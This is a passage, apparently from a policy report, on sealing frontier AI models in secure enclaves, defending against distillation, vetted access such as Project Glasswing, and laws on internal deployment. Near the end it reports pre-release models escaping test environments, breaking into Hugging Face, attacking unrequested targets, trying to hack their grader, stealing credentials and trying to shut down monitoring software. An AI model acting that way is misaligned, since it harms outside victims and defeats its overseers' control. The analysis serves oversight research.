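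A second defence is to look for bulk collection. A single request for help with data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of linked accounts look suspicious. Anthropic runs software that looks for such patterns, traces linked accounts to a company and bans them together. It can also ask users it suspects to prove who they are. But accounts are easy to replace. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

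Some rivals don't need to query the model themselves. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from companies that had resold access and saved the results. The resellers' customers had asked questions for their own purposes, so their questions showed no suspicious pattern for Anthropic to find.

With Fable 5, Anthropic added the fallback described earlier, in which Opus 4.8 answers requests that look like distillation. A rival that triggers it learns from the weaker model, so the fallback protects Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, but the rival can still copy Opus 4.8. Anthropic also tells users when this happens, which is fair to honest customers but lets rivals know what kinds of requests they need to disguise.

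Some evidence suggests that strong filters lead copiers to switch to other models. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills but gave up after Anthropic's filters spoiled its results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. So even if a developer guards its newest derivative carefully, copiers could still get similar skills from an older derivative or from a competitor's model.

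The three American agencies recommend quietly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful for training. This would give the copier less warning than Anthropic's fallback does. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing it.

By October, Anthropic had early evidence that its newer methods worked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that they cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The filters wrongly flag less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), though customers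 may have to pay for blocked requests.

Even a 99 per cent cut in exchanges may not stop a campaign as large as Alibaba's. Lambert puts a useful training set at around a million examples. A 99 per cent cut would reduce Alibaba's 1.6 million exchanges a day to about 16,000, but it could still collect a million in two months. After a 90 per cent cut, it could do so in six days. Either cut would only delay a determined copier, unless the remaining exchanges were also much less useful. The estimate also can't include copying that Anthropic fails to notice.

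### How many months the seal is worth

Nobody seems to have measured how much of its lead a developer keeps when it seals its best model and sells a derivative. A rough estimate needs three numbers. One is how far the derivative is behind the sealed model, in months of progress (g). Another is how long a rival takes to match a model that it can query (k). The last is how far behind the rival would be if it had no access to the developer's models at all (m). If the rival trains on the derivative's answers, its distance behind the sealed model is roughly:

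**lead = g + k, up to a maximum of m**

If the rival steals the derivative's weights, k drops to zero.

SCSP's figures help estimate k. On Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 tests, the best American model scored about 142 in January 2025, and Fable 5, launched in June 2026, scored 163. That is 21 points in 17 months, or about 1.2 a month. Kimi K3 scored 158, which at that rate put it about four months behind Fable 5. By the same conversion, the gap was around seven months in November 2025. SCSP read some of these scores off a chart and warns that they can't show how much of the catching up came from distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, which is compatible with either figure. A 2024 Epoch AI estimate, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), gave a much wider range of 5 to 22 months.

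The sceptics and the American agencies disagree mainly about m, which is the hardest number to know. If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, a rival without it might be a year behind. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues instead that restricting Mythos or Fable would set some companies back only temporarily, and that the big ones have plenty of their own data. In that case m might be only five months. The table uses four months for k and tries both values of m.

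| Rival's method, and m | Best model on sale | Derivative 2 months behind | Derivative 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on answers, m = 12 | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| Steals weights, m = 12 | None | 2 months | 6 months |
| Trains on answers, m = 5 | 4 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| Steals weights, m = 5 | None | 2 months | 5 months |

If the sceptics are right, distillation gives away little of the sealed model, but imitators would soon catch up anyway, so sealing it adds only about a month to the developer's lead. Sealing still helps protect the model from theft. If the agencies are right, sealing adds more to the lead, and the developer has a stronger reason to sell a worse derivative.

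Recent releases suggest that a good derivative would not be far behind the sealed model. GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of GPT-6 Astra on a broad index in under a month, and GPT-6.2 Sol matched it in about two and a half months, though OpenAI may not have distilled either from Astra. Interconnects suggests that Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Opus largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from internal versions of Opus. A reasonable guess is therefore that the seal adds one to three months of lead for a developer that sells the best derivative it can make. The advantage could be larger on long research tasks, where imitation works less well and index scores are less informative.

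A developer could add more months by selling an older model, though customers quickly lose interest in those. It could also guard the derivative's weights better than an ordinary product's. A rival would then have to imitate the derivative instead of stealing it, which on these figures would gain the developer up to four months without making the product worse.

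## Access for vetted researchers, companies and governments

A developer that seals its strongest model could still let vetted outsiders use it. This would recover more of the lost benefit if these users need only finished results than if they need long working sessions with the model, which are much harder to provide from an enclave. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the largest trial of vetted access so far, used a model on commercial cloud services, so it tested vetting without a sealed enclave.

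### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the general public because it was so good at hacking. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that in testing, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser and wrote working programs to exploit them. Engineers with no security training asked it to find flaws overnight and had complete exploits by morning. The same skill can help software maintainers find flaws before attackers do, so Anthropic offered the model to selected defenders.

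Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners other than Anthropic: the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Mythos Preview. Besides the $100 million in usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners could query the model through Anthropic's API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos Preview from general release and restricted who could use it, but this arrangement did not seal the model.

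By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox comparison gives some idea of what defenders lose with a weaker model, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

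Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Few of the serious flaws it found had been fixed, as the table shows.

| Stage, as of May 22 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
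| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them. Anthropic expected more patches soon because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Over three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Most were fixing their own code, which is quicker than waiting for volunteers.

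These figures support the case for an enclave. When one model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, giving it to many more users adds less protection than it seems to. A weaker model on sale can also do much of the repair work.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws in code. He also finds the low number of patches strange and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers some evidence against his first point. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. But attacking a network is a different skill from finding flaws in code. Schneier's complaint about the data is fair, because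 outsiders have little way to check what a company and its partners say about a model only they can use.

By October the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Two days after that report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It began sending engineers to work on site with the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and offered free scans to open-source projects.

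### A guessed web address

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group of outsiders gained access to it. They belonged to a private Discord channel that gathers information about unreleased models. According to The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg investigation, they guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic names its other models, apparently with some help from an employee of an Anthropic contractor. They used the model regularly and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

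Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a Discord group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access extended beyond that vendor or affected its own core systems. The group told Bloomberg it had been building simple websites, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. Nobody reported that the group had copied the model's weights.

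The access controls failed here because a contractor's systems offered a way around them. An enclave with no outside connection would have no web address to guess, but it could still have too many authorised users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, who thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. "It was bound to happen," he said. He also asserted, without giving evidence, that China must already have got in.

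A small calculation supports Lindner's first point. Suppose 2,500 people can use a model, and each has one chance in a thousand of letting in an outsider during a year. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

**1 − 0.999^2,500 ≈ 92%**

If each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a leak, the chance that at least one of a dozen users does so is about 1.2 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but a long list of remote users makes a leak likely at any plausible figure. Users who have to come to a guarded building are safer because they can't lend someone else their login.

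### One set of weights, several sets of filters

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model under different access rules. The filters are separate from the model, so Anthropic can remove them for one subject and keep them for another. It planned to offer a biology tier to a small number of researchers.

| User | Filters on hacking | Filters on biology and chemistry |
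|---|---|---|
| The public (Fable 5) | On | On |
| Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | Lifted | On |
| Selected biology researchers (planned in June) | On | Lifted |

Anthropic treated biologists separately because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, as it had done before, was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models without any training for the task. Gene therapies use such viruses, but someone could also apply the skill to dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore widened Fable 5's filters to cover most biology and chemistry, which kept many legitimate scientists, as well as would-be attackers, from using the stronger model.

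The American government's ban interrupted access to both models three days after the launch. The biology tier came later, with the next version. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company had worked with the US government to enrol the first participants, and that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The public version, Fable 5.1, was also less restricted than before. Customers could now use it to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them, and its hacking filters intervened about 60 per cent less often.

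Test scores suggest that filtering a model reduces what ordinary users can do with it much less than sealing it would. On a test of scientific research reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the vetted model scored 75.3 per cent in November and the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6. Opus 5.5, the kind of model a company might sell if it sealed Fable, scored 58.7. The filters matter far more to people who work on the blocked subjects, and one set of scores can't measure how much useful work they lose. For most customers, vetted access to a sealed model would have to make up for a gap of about 16 points on a test like this, compared with less than one point under the present arrangement.

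Because all three kinds of user depend on the same weights, Anthropic could seal Mythos only if it stopped selling Fable too, or trained a separate model for the public.

### What applicants have to prove

Anthropic merged its arrangements for security teams in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1 and cheaper models. Blanco (2026), in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, lists them as Defense, Red Team and Specialized. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the teams accept closer monitoring in return for weaker filters.

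OpenAI also varies its filters by user. Vetted security teams get models that refuse less, while accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses a wider range of requests. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is limited to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and requires the research to fit the institution's mission. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. These checks are reasonable, but a capable scientist without an institution would struggle to pass them.

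OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how long they restrict access to their strongest models. OpenAI has mostly used early access for partners as a short stage before a general release. It released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners in June and to everyone in July. With GPT-6 Astra, it started with a limited set of organisations and planned to reach all its paying customers within days. Anthropic has kept access to the Mythos versions restricted while selling the same model, with filters, as Fable.

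In February 2025 Google similarly used a trusted tester programme to give research organisations access to its AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0, which Google was already offering to the public, so the programme restricted a particular use of a model and did not hold back a stronger one. It is therefore weak evidence of how Google would share a model it considered too dangerous to sell.

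### Governments as testers and users

Some government agencies want access to a model to test how dangerous it is, and others want to use it to defend their own networks.

For tests of OpenAI's models published on December 1, 2026, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its April test and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. A real attack would probably be harder, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

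The testers ran the models with their hacking safeguards off, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't show what the models do in public use. Turning the safeguards off made the test worth running, because a tester with only the public version would mostly have measured the filters and learned little about what a thief could do with the weights. AISI didn't need a copy of the weights for this, since the model only had to send commands to the simulated network and read the replies.

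A similar test could run at an enclave, with the simulated network installed as screened software on the isolated network around the Weight Enclaves. Getting the testers in might be harder, because AISI is a foreign agency and the draft SL5 standard has no settled way to vet foreign citizens.

American agencies had uneven access to Mythos Preview. In April the National Security Agency was using it and a Commerce Department centre was reportedly testing it, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA helps protect the country's essential infrastructure, which is close to the stated purpose of Glasswing. Nobody has publicly explained why it was left out. Axios says turmoil and cuts at the agency may have slowed it down.

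The government's dispute with Anthropic complicated federal access. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, while the White House was negotiating for federal use of the model, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports. CISA got full access in June, about two months after the Discord group, but the White House still hadn't told it how to use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Technology chiefs at other agencies also complained of a lack of direction, and Defense One (2026) found that some were still waiting for access.

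An enclave could make these problems worse, though it would not have caused them. Anthropic could give CISA a login once everyone agreed, but a visit to a sealed site would also require clearances, escorts and a place in the queue. An agency out of favour might wait a long time.

### What outsiders could do at an enclave

#### Getting results without the model

Since August, Anthropic has offered some customers the results of Mythos 5's work without letting them prompt it directly. Customers of its Claude Security product submit code, Mythos scans it, and they receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because customers cannot ask the model for an attack. Other security companies are building Mythos into their own products in the same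 way.

This service would suit an enclave well because its output is small. If a description of a flaw and its repair take up 20 kilobytes, the descriptions and repairs for all 100,000 flaws found with Glasswing's help would total 2 GB. An enclave limited to sending out 1 GB a day could send them all in two days, even without compression. The customers' code would be much larger, but the limit doesn't apply to incoming data.

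Biology would suit the enclave even better because its designs can be very short. The sequence of a protein of 100 amino acids can be written in 100 letters. Nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 chosen targets did so in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. Outside laboratories had to make and test the proteins, so a short delay at the enclave would hardly matter. But a design for something dangerous could leave the enclave just as easily, so someone would have to check the model's designs.

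Results-only services also have weaknesses. Attackers could use a list of flaws in widely used code against anyone who hasn't installed the fixes. Customers have to trust the developer with their own code. The draft SL5 standard would require the enclave to hold that code in a separate area until it passed checks, but the drafters admit that existing checks can't reliably catch tampering by a skilled attacker.

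#### Which research needs what

Researchers who study the model itself usually need more than a finished result. The table sorts their work by the access it requires.

| Access | Research that needs it | Possible on a visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Measuring how well the public version answers and when it refuses | Yes |
| Unfiltered queries | Measuring hacking or biology skills, or using them for defence and medicine | Yes, with the necessary tools brought in as screened software |
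| Fine-tuning, meaning further training | Finding out how easily a thief could remove the model's refusals, or whether it hides some abilities | Yes, if the retrained copy stays inside |
| The model's internal activity | Looking for signs of deception that don't appear in the answers | Yes, if the analysis also runs inside |
| A copy of the weights | Altering and running the model without permission, and letting other researchers repeat the work | No |

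Researchers can run large tests under a tight limit on outgoing data if the grading happens inside the enclave. Suppose a researcher puts 100,000 questions to the model and gets answers of 1,000 tokens each. At 4 bytes a token, the answers come to 400 MB, or 40 per cent of a 1 GB daily allowance. If a program inside the enclave grades them and sends out one character per answer, the researcher needs only 100 KB. The researcher would then have to read a sample of the answers on site to check the grading.

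Recording the model's internal activity is a much larger problem because it produces so much data. If the model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes a number, the record grows by 2 MB per token. A full record of one 1,000-token answer would take up 2 GB, which is two days of the enclave's allowance. Researchers could not take the record home to study, so they would have to bring their methods to the enclave.

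Under the draft standard's rules on signed code, a visitor who noticed something odd might wait days for permission to run the obvious next test. A developer could set aside one replica on separate machines, with looser rules and no outgoing line, and let visitors leave with only a reviewed written report. This would weaken the protection against a malicious visitor but keep the limit on what could leave electronically.

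Researchers who need a copy of the weights could continue to work on open models. Much of what they learn about methods may carry over to a stronger model. But they would miss any fault that appears only in the sealed model, and nobody outside could repeat an experiment on it without the developer's consent.

#### How many people could come

In June, Anthropic raised the number of organisations with access to Mythos Preview to about 200. If each sent two people to an enclave for one week a year, the site would have about eight visitors at a time, and one or two escorts could manage them. A programme the size of Glasswing in June could therefore provide access through visits, if a week a year were enough.

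Access by visit could not grow much further. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. With 200,000 organisations on the same schedule, the enclave would have almost 7,700 visitors at a time. At that scale, the operator would have to choose between sending results out of the enclave and selling a weaker model.

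### Who gets left out, and who chooses

Anthropic chose its June partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. This is a sensible way to allocate a small number of places, because one repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. A small hospital benefits when its suppliers fix their products, even if nobody there uses Mythos. However, its suppliers won't find mistakes in how the hospital set up its own network.

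Outsiders can't easily check how well Anthropic applied its rule. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new members. A few have become known in other ways. BT was the first British firm to join publicly, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency got access, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) mentions a small number of unnamed Indian organisations. There may be good reasons to withhold the names, since attackers could use a list of users to decide whom to approach, but doing so also hides any favouritism.

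Access to a better model could give CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks an advantage over competing security firms that are still waiting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic was still working on a formal application process for Mythos and had no date for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Security teams can now apply, which is fairer than lobbying, though Anthropic still decides who gets access.

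Governments increasingly help decide who gets access. The US government approved the first users of GPT-5.6 Sol by name, and Anthropic coordinates its expansion of Mythos access with the government. Officials know more than a company does about which power stations matter most, and they answer to voters. But they also have allies and enemies, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, and people in other countries can't vote for them. When Mythos 5.1 came out, British hospitals and German grid operators could not apply on equal terms with American ones.

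Researchers who want to criticise the developer are in the weakest position. A company has less interest in admitting people who will find flaws in its model than people who will find flaws in other companies' software. Anyone who relies on the company to renew their access also has a reason to soften critical findings.

Astronomers face a similar shortage of time on large telescopes. Their partial solution is commonly to have panels of other scientists award it according to the merit of the proposals. An enclave's owner could reserve a share of the model's time for an independent panel to allot, and let the company refuse an applicant only for a stated security reason. The panel would have to include people who understand both the research and the threat. It could also publish how many applicants it turned away, which neither company's current programme is designed to show.

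## The gap between withheld and public models, and who can see it

Few outsiders would use a sealed model, so everyone else would have to rely on what its developer told them. The public would keep using weaker models and might not know how large the gap was. The developer could disclose the gap without releasing the model, but American state laws require a detailed public report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders.

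### How long companies keep new models to themselves

Outsiders rarely know even roughly when a company started using a model internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) collects three cases from the companies' own documents. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 for about six months before launching it. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before launch, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for much longer.

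The public waits longer if the company announces a model without selling it. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public could buy a comparable model, Fable 5, which went on sale with filters on June 9.

All these models eventually became public knowledge. Outsiders can't measure the delay for a model a company has never mentioned, so the longest delays are probably missing.

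The same delay hides more when progress is faster:

**gap in ability = pace of progress × delay**

The table converts each delay into points on Epoch AI's index, both at the pace of about 1.2 points a month calculated earlier and at twice that pace, to allow for the speed-up METR found at Anthropic.

| Delay | Gap at 1.2 points a month | Gap at 2.4 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
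| 15 weeks | 4.1 points | 8.3 points |
| 6 months | 7.2 points | 14.4 points |

The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 5 points below Fable 5. At the faster pace, a 15-week delay would put a company's customers more than 5 points behind its staff. METR measured progress on different tasks, so the last column is only an illustration.

A permanently sealed model has no release date, so the gap between it and public models can't be measured as the time until its release. The gap would depend on how much of the sealed model's ability the developer put into the smaller models derived from it, and only people with access to both could measure that.

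Published results also give a glimpse of the models companies are holding back. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had never released, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced by an unreleased model, followed in November. Mathematics is unusually well suited to demonstrating a secret model because other people can check a proof without using the model that found it. But the companies chose which results to publish, and the proofs don't show how often the model failed, what it cost to run or how it behaves when nobody is watching.

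The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to grow even without enclaves. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, make arrangements with cloud providers, and train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from research. If models start to replace whole jobs, each release might also provoke a political reaction that private use would avoid. Like the SL5 Task Force, Patel expects the leading company to value its model's research more than sales of the model.

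An enclave would add one more obstacle to release, because the company would have to put the weights on the kind of server it built the enclave to avoid.

### How outsiders learned of a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its pre-release models had helped hundreds of AI agents escape an isolated test environment and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises a later account by Anthropic's chief executive, who said the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

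虎嗅 traces the story to OpenAI's own safety report. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing it, but the break-in's outside victim, Hugging Face, might have found evidence of the break-in anyway. An enclave with no outside connection would have prevented that harm because the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. But if they had attacked another system inside the enclave, no outsider would have had any evidence to find.

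Outsiders might then have to depend on employees for information. Anthropic insiders told reporters that one of the company's unreleased models had stolen credentials, broken out of its test environment and tried to shut down the software monitoring it. At a sealed site, fewer employees would know about such an episode, and they would have promised not to discuss much of their work.

### Laws written with released models in mind

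Stix and colleagues found little sign in April 2025 that anyone was governing models used only inside AI companies. They worried about two dangers that can arise even if a company releases nothing. The company might unknowingly use a model with hidden goals to automate its research, perhaps including its safety research. It might also make very fast progress in secret and gain enough power to disrupt democratic government.

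They also recommend testing a model for hidden goals before staff use it, granting access according to need and perhaps security clearance, and preparing emergency plans with governments. They drew partly on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which commonly limit who inside an organisation may handle the hazardous products it makes. An enclave would already strictly limit access, but the tests and emergency plans would be extra work.

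Stix and colleagues also read more than 20 existing and proposed laws and thought most used "deploy" loosely enough to cover internal use. California and New York have since passed laws that define the term more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and that deal with internal use in separate clauses.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 already applies. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Of the two invented models compared earlier, the large one would just exceed the training threshold, at 1.2×10²⁶ operations, and the small one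 would fall well below it.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws require the same public documents. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use and protects unreleased weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the framework, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak one and following it.

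The more detailed public document, a transparency report, is due when a company deploys a model. It must summarise the developer's risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company that keeps a model for its own staff never has to publish one. In New York, giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment either. A sealed model would therefore need a public report if a dozen approved customers used it, but not if a dozen government testers did. It is less clear whether a company that sells only the model's results would have to publish one.

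For internal use, both states rely on confidential summaries. The table compares them with the European Union's Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to report on internal use | Developers above both thresholds | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
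| What they submit | A summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule | A safety framework, and a detailed report once the model counts as being on the market |
| Who reads it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

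The public can't request the Californian or New York summaries. California's office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, according to the law's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's office may pass the summaries to other parts of government, while the matching clause in California mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. California will start producing an annual report on incidents in 2027, and New York in 2028, but both reports will combine the cases and remove the names.

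New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than half an hour at its third-quarter rate, so the fines alone are unlikely to matter much to the company.

The theft of a sealed model might not count as a "critical safety incident" under the RAISE Act, which covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A spy agency that copied the file and used it for research would cause neither, at least at first. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so lawyers could dispute whether it would qualify. The stricter EU Code requires companies to report serious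 cybersecurity breaches even when they involve an unreleased model.

#### The European Union

The European rules are less clear about a model that never leaves the company. The AI Act covers general-purpose models once a company places them on the market. Its preamble counts a model as on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include in-house use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models companies use for their own operations, but say key boundaries are untested. Delaney and colleagues also call the European law less clear-cut than the law in the two American states.

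As passed in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers that sign the Code promise to assess such a model throughout its life and to guard against insider threats, including a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. They must also tell the AI Office how they have used the model, including to develop other models, but this information goes in the detailed report. For a model used only in-house, Kwon and Casper expect the Office to receive mainly a high-level framework. If the broad reading of "on the market" is right, the Office could presumably require more.

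#### Three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found three general weaknesses in the American and European rules, one of which is unclear scope. California and New York require a company to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither state defines the term, so a company could treat months of daily use as part of development.

The rules are also written for products that stay much the same between reviews. A company can retrain an internal model on its own code, give it new tools and connect it to other models without ever releasing it. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and alters every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, although the company judged each change too small to report.

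Third, regulators can't ask about a model they don't know exists. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask. New York will require every large developer to register, but registration won't reveal which models each one has. Even the quarterly summaries contain only the company's account, without the test data behind it.

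Sealing makes this third weakness worse, because customers and researchers who might notice a problem can't use the model. California at least protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law.

### What a useful report would contain

The laws let companies decide what goes into their summaries. Delaney and colleagues propose a common report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. It would cover two threats separately, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals one, and assess whether each has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. A company might argue, for example, that its model lacks the skill to sabotage research, that the model has shown no inclination to do so in tests, or that the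 company's monitors would catch an attempt.

Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks skill will stop holding as models improve. An enclave mainly reduces a model's opportunity to cause harm. Delaney and colleagues think limited opportunity is a strong argument for safety only if people regularly try to defeat the controls, and they consider it fragile to rely on controls alone against a powerful model with bad goals.

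If a more capable model or a serious incident undermined the old argument, the company would have 14 days to submit a new one. Otherwise it would report every three months. Each report would have to include the best objections to its conclusion. The proposal leaves out theft by outsiders acting alone, on the grounds that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. A sealed site's defences against foreign hackers would therefore need a separate assessment.

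Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, start with the questions a report should answer. They cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if the public can use it too. Four of their questions would give outsiders the most information for the least risk:

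- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards does the company use?
- How much of the code for training its next models does a human expert review, and how?

They want answers every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The question about human review seems especially useful for an enclave full of automated researchers. A falling percentage would show that people were losing track of how the company builds its models, and a thief would learn almost nothing from the published figure.

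### Could a company hide the weights and publish the abilities?

The proposals above largely support the earlier reply that sealing a model doesn't require hiding what it can do. The table combines these proposals with others that apply to an enclave.

| Subject | Safe to publish | For a regulator or trusted evaluator | Useful to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
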